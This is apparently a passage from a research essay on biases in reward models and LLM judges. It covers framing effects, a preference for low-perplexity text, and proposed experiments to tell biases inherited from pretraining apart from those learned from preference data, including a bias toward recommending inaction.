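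People do something similar. Christian and colleagues describe a choice between an exciting holiday with many attractions and many drawbacks, such as its price and a long journey, and a local trip with few of either. People tend to pick the exciting holiday both when asked which they would prefer and when asked which they would cancel, because the first question directs attention to the attractions and the second to the drawbacks.

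Asking what to choose and asking what to give up can produce different answers about the same two options. Raters normally say which reply is better, not which is worse, so a reward model trained on their labels may be less reliable when a patient asks which option to rule out than when she asks which to take. A test of δ should include both questions. Otherwise, a preference for continuing the infusions might only reflect whether the prompt was worded as "Should I carry on?" or "Should I cancel?"

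"Depends" and "impossible" were among the few tokens that the reward models rated highly as both the best thing ever and the worst. These are ways of not answering, so they resemble refusals more than defaults. In one Gemma-based reward model, longer strings that stressed how subjective the question is also scored well, especially for the worst thing. Some of the searches that found these strings started from a sentence about subjectivity, but another that started from a row of x's found similar strings.

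### Judges that favour probable text

Single words are a poor test of familiarity, since a common word can be a surprising thing to say in context. Studies of LLM judges use a better measure, perplexity, which shows how surprising a whole text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ).

Low perplexity means that the text is familiar to the model. Perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and 10 if it gives every token a probability of 0.1.

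Good writing may well be more probable than bad writing, so judges that prefer probable text aren't necessarily biased. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) accounts for this by subtracting human scores from the judge's scores and testing whether the difference rises with the text's likelihood. The paper calls such a rise likelihood bias and reports it in judges built on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B, on the tasks of describing data in sentences and correcting grammar. A method for reducing the bias also brought the judges' scores closer to the human ones in many cases.

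*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) reports a similar pattern in GPT-4's ratings of news summaries. The summaries to which GPT-4 gave top marks had lower perplexity on average than those to which experts gave top marks, and the ones it marked down had higher perplexity. GPT-4 also gave lower ratings to summaries of surprising articles, while the experts' ratings showed no such link. This second result is stronger evidence of bias, because a surprising article doesn't make its summary worse.

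Familiarity may also explain why language models often rate their own writing too highly. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), nearly all the judges gave higher ratings to replies with lower perplexity, whether or not the judge had written them. A model's own writing tends to have low perplexity for that model, so its high self-ratings could come from a general preference for probable text.

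More recent work suggests that perplexity only partly explains judges' preferences. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) studied the judge M-Prometheus-14B on questions with answers in different languages. Differences in perplexity correlated with the judge's preferences at only about −0.3 to −0.4, accounting for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. At any given difference in perplexity, the judge was more likely to pick an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one. A bias towards one kind of content can evidently remain after accounting for perplexity, and the same might be true of a bias towards inaction.

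### Does the liking for familiar text come from pretraining?

Pretraining is a likely source of GPT-4's bias toward familiar summaries, because it is the stage at which a model learns which text is probable. The comparisons with human scores give this some support. If experts don't share the bias, GPT-4 is unlikely to have learned it from them, but those experts didn't label its preference data. Ordinary raters work quickly and may well reward text that reads smoothly, so preference training could have taught the bias or strengthened it.

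Revel and colleagues found that their reward model and the language model that labelled their data often disagreed with the human labels on the same pairs, although the two had been trained independently. They suspect that both models represent helpfulness and harmlessness in the same way, perhaps because of their pretraining data. The researchers had no access to those data, so they could not check this.

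Raters can't know which base model a developer will use, and this offers a way to separate the two sources. Let ℓ_A(y) be the average log-probability per token that base model A gives to reply y. Suppose the score from a reward model built on A is

r_A(y) = q(y) + κ ℓ_A(y),

where q(y) is whatever the preference data teach, including any liking that raters have for familiar text, and κ is the strength of the inherited bias. A second reward model, built on base model B and trained on the same pairs, has the same q(y). In the difference between the two scores, q(y) cancels:

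r_A(y) − r_B(y) = κ (ℓ_A(y) − ℓ_B(y)).

If κ is above zero, each reward model favours replies that are especially probable under its own base model. Suppose base model A gives "let the infusions run" an average log-probability of −1.0 and base model B gives it −1.6, while both give "cancel them" −1.4. With κ = 0.5, the inherited bias raises the score for continuing, relative to cancelling, by 0.2 in the reward model built on A and lowers it by 0.1 in the one built on B. If the preference data add 0.3 in favour of continuing to both, the gaps are 0.5 and 0.2. The preference data can account for both gaps being positive, but the 0.3 difference between them comes from the base models.

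The equation is a simplification. In real reward models, κ may differ between base models, and the scores would first need rescaling. Like the crossed design, this method would also miss any bias toward text to which A and B assign equal probability, because that bias would cancel out. The controlled runs that revealed the gap between agency and communion words would still be convenient for trying the method, because both the starting models and the reward models are available.

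Measuring δ with several paraphrases of each reply would be better than comparing only replies with equal perplexity. Matching on perplexity is meant to control for wording, since a judge may score the reply that recommends inaction higher just because it is worded more familiarly. But matching could also remove the prior that the researcher is looking for, because a base model that assigns a high probability to patients continuing their infusions will find "let the infusions run" more probable for that reason. If the paraphrases that recommend continuing are more probable in nearly every wording, the difference probably comes from the recommendation.

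The paraphrases should match in tone as well. Revel and colleagues had a language model reword a sample of their preference data without changing the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71% of pairs, and only changes in how positive a text sounded clearly mattered.

### An alternative that the text mentions

None of the reward-model studies described so far varied whether a text mentions an option that someone did not take. The nearest evidence is that Shwartz and Choi's small language models often gave too little weight to the "not" in sentences about what someone did not do. Christian and colleagues found that one reward model gave a high score to a short answer containing "regret" when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever. This shows that the model treats regret as bad, but it doesn't show how the model scores the options that people regret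 passing up.

A small experiment could start from one sentence. Suppose a woman has had worrying test results, and the prompt asks for a sentence about her evening. The researcher scores two replies:

- "She could have told her sister, but kept quiet."
- "She kept quiet."

If the first sentence scores 0.6 higher, the mentioned alternative may have helped, but so may the extra length, the added detail or the hint of conflict. A useful comparison is to swap the two options and score "She could have kept quiet, but told her sister" against "She told her sister." If the longer sentence again scores 0.6 higher, the reward model probably gives higher scores to fuller sentences, or to mentioned alternatives of any kind. If it scores only 0.2 higher, the kind of alternative seems to matter. Either way, the scores would measure which sentence is better written, not which choice the reward model would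 score higher as advice.

A more revealing test would put the story in the prompt and score advice about what she should do next. Both versions of the prompt have to mention the sister, since advice to tell her would otherwise refer to someone the prompt never introduced. One could read "Her sister was with her all evening. She kept quiet." and the other "Her sister was with her all evening. She could have told her, but kept quiet." Suppose that with the first prompt, advice to tell the sister scores 0.2 below advice to stay silent, and with the second it scores 0.3 above. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, mentioning the alternative would raise the win rate of advice to tell her from about 45% to about 57%.

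That change would show that a narrated alternative can affect how a reward model scores advice, but not that the effect came from pretraining. "She could have told her" suggests that there was a good moment to speak and that the writer may think she missed it, and a sensible human adviser might respond to the same hint. The test would therefore also need a human benchmark and a crossed design. If the gap moved by 0.5 with one base model and 0.1 with another, the base model would be part of the explanation.

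If the gap did not change, mentioned alternatives might not affect the reward model's scores. Or the scores might already have reflected the option of telling the sister before it was mentioned, because she was in the room.

The wording would also matter. If a base model disfavours alternatives raised in deliberation and favours those raised in hindsight, "She thought about telling her sister" might lower the score of advice to tell the sister, while "She should have told her sister" might raise it. A test that averaged the two could show no effect because the opposite effects cancelled out.
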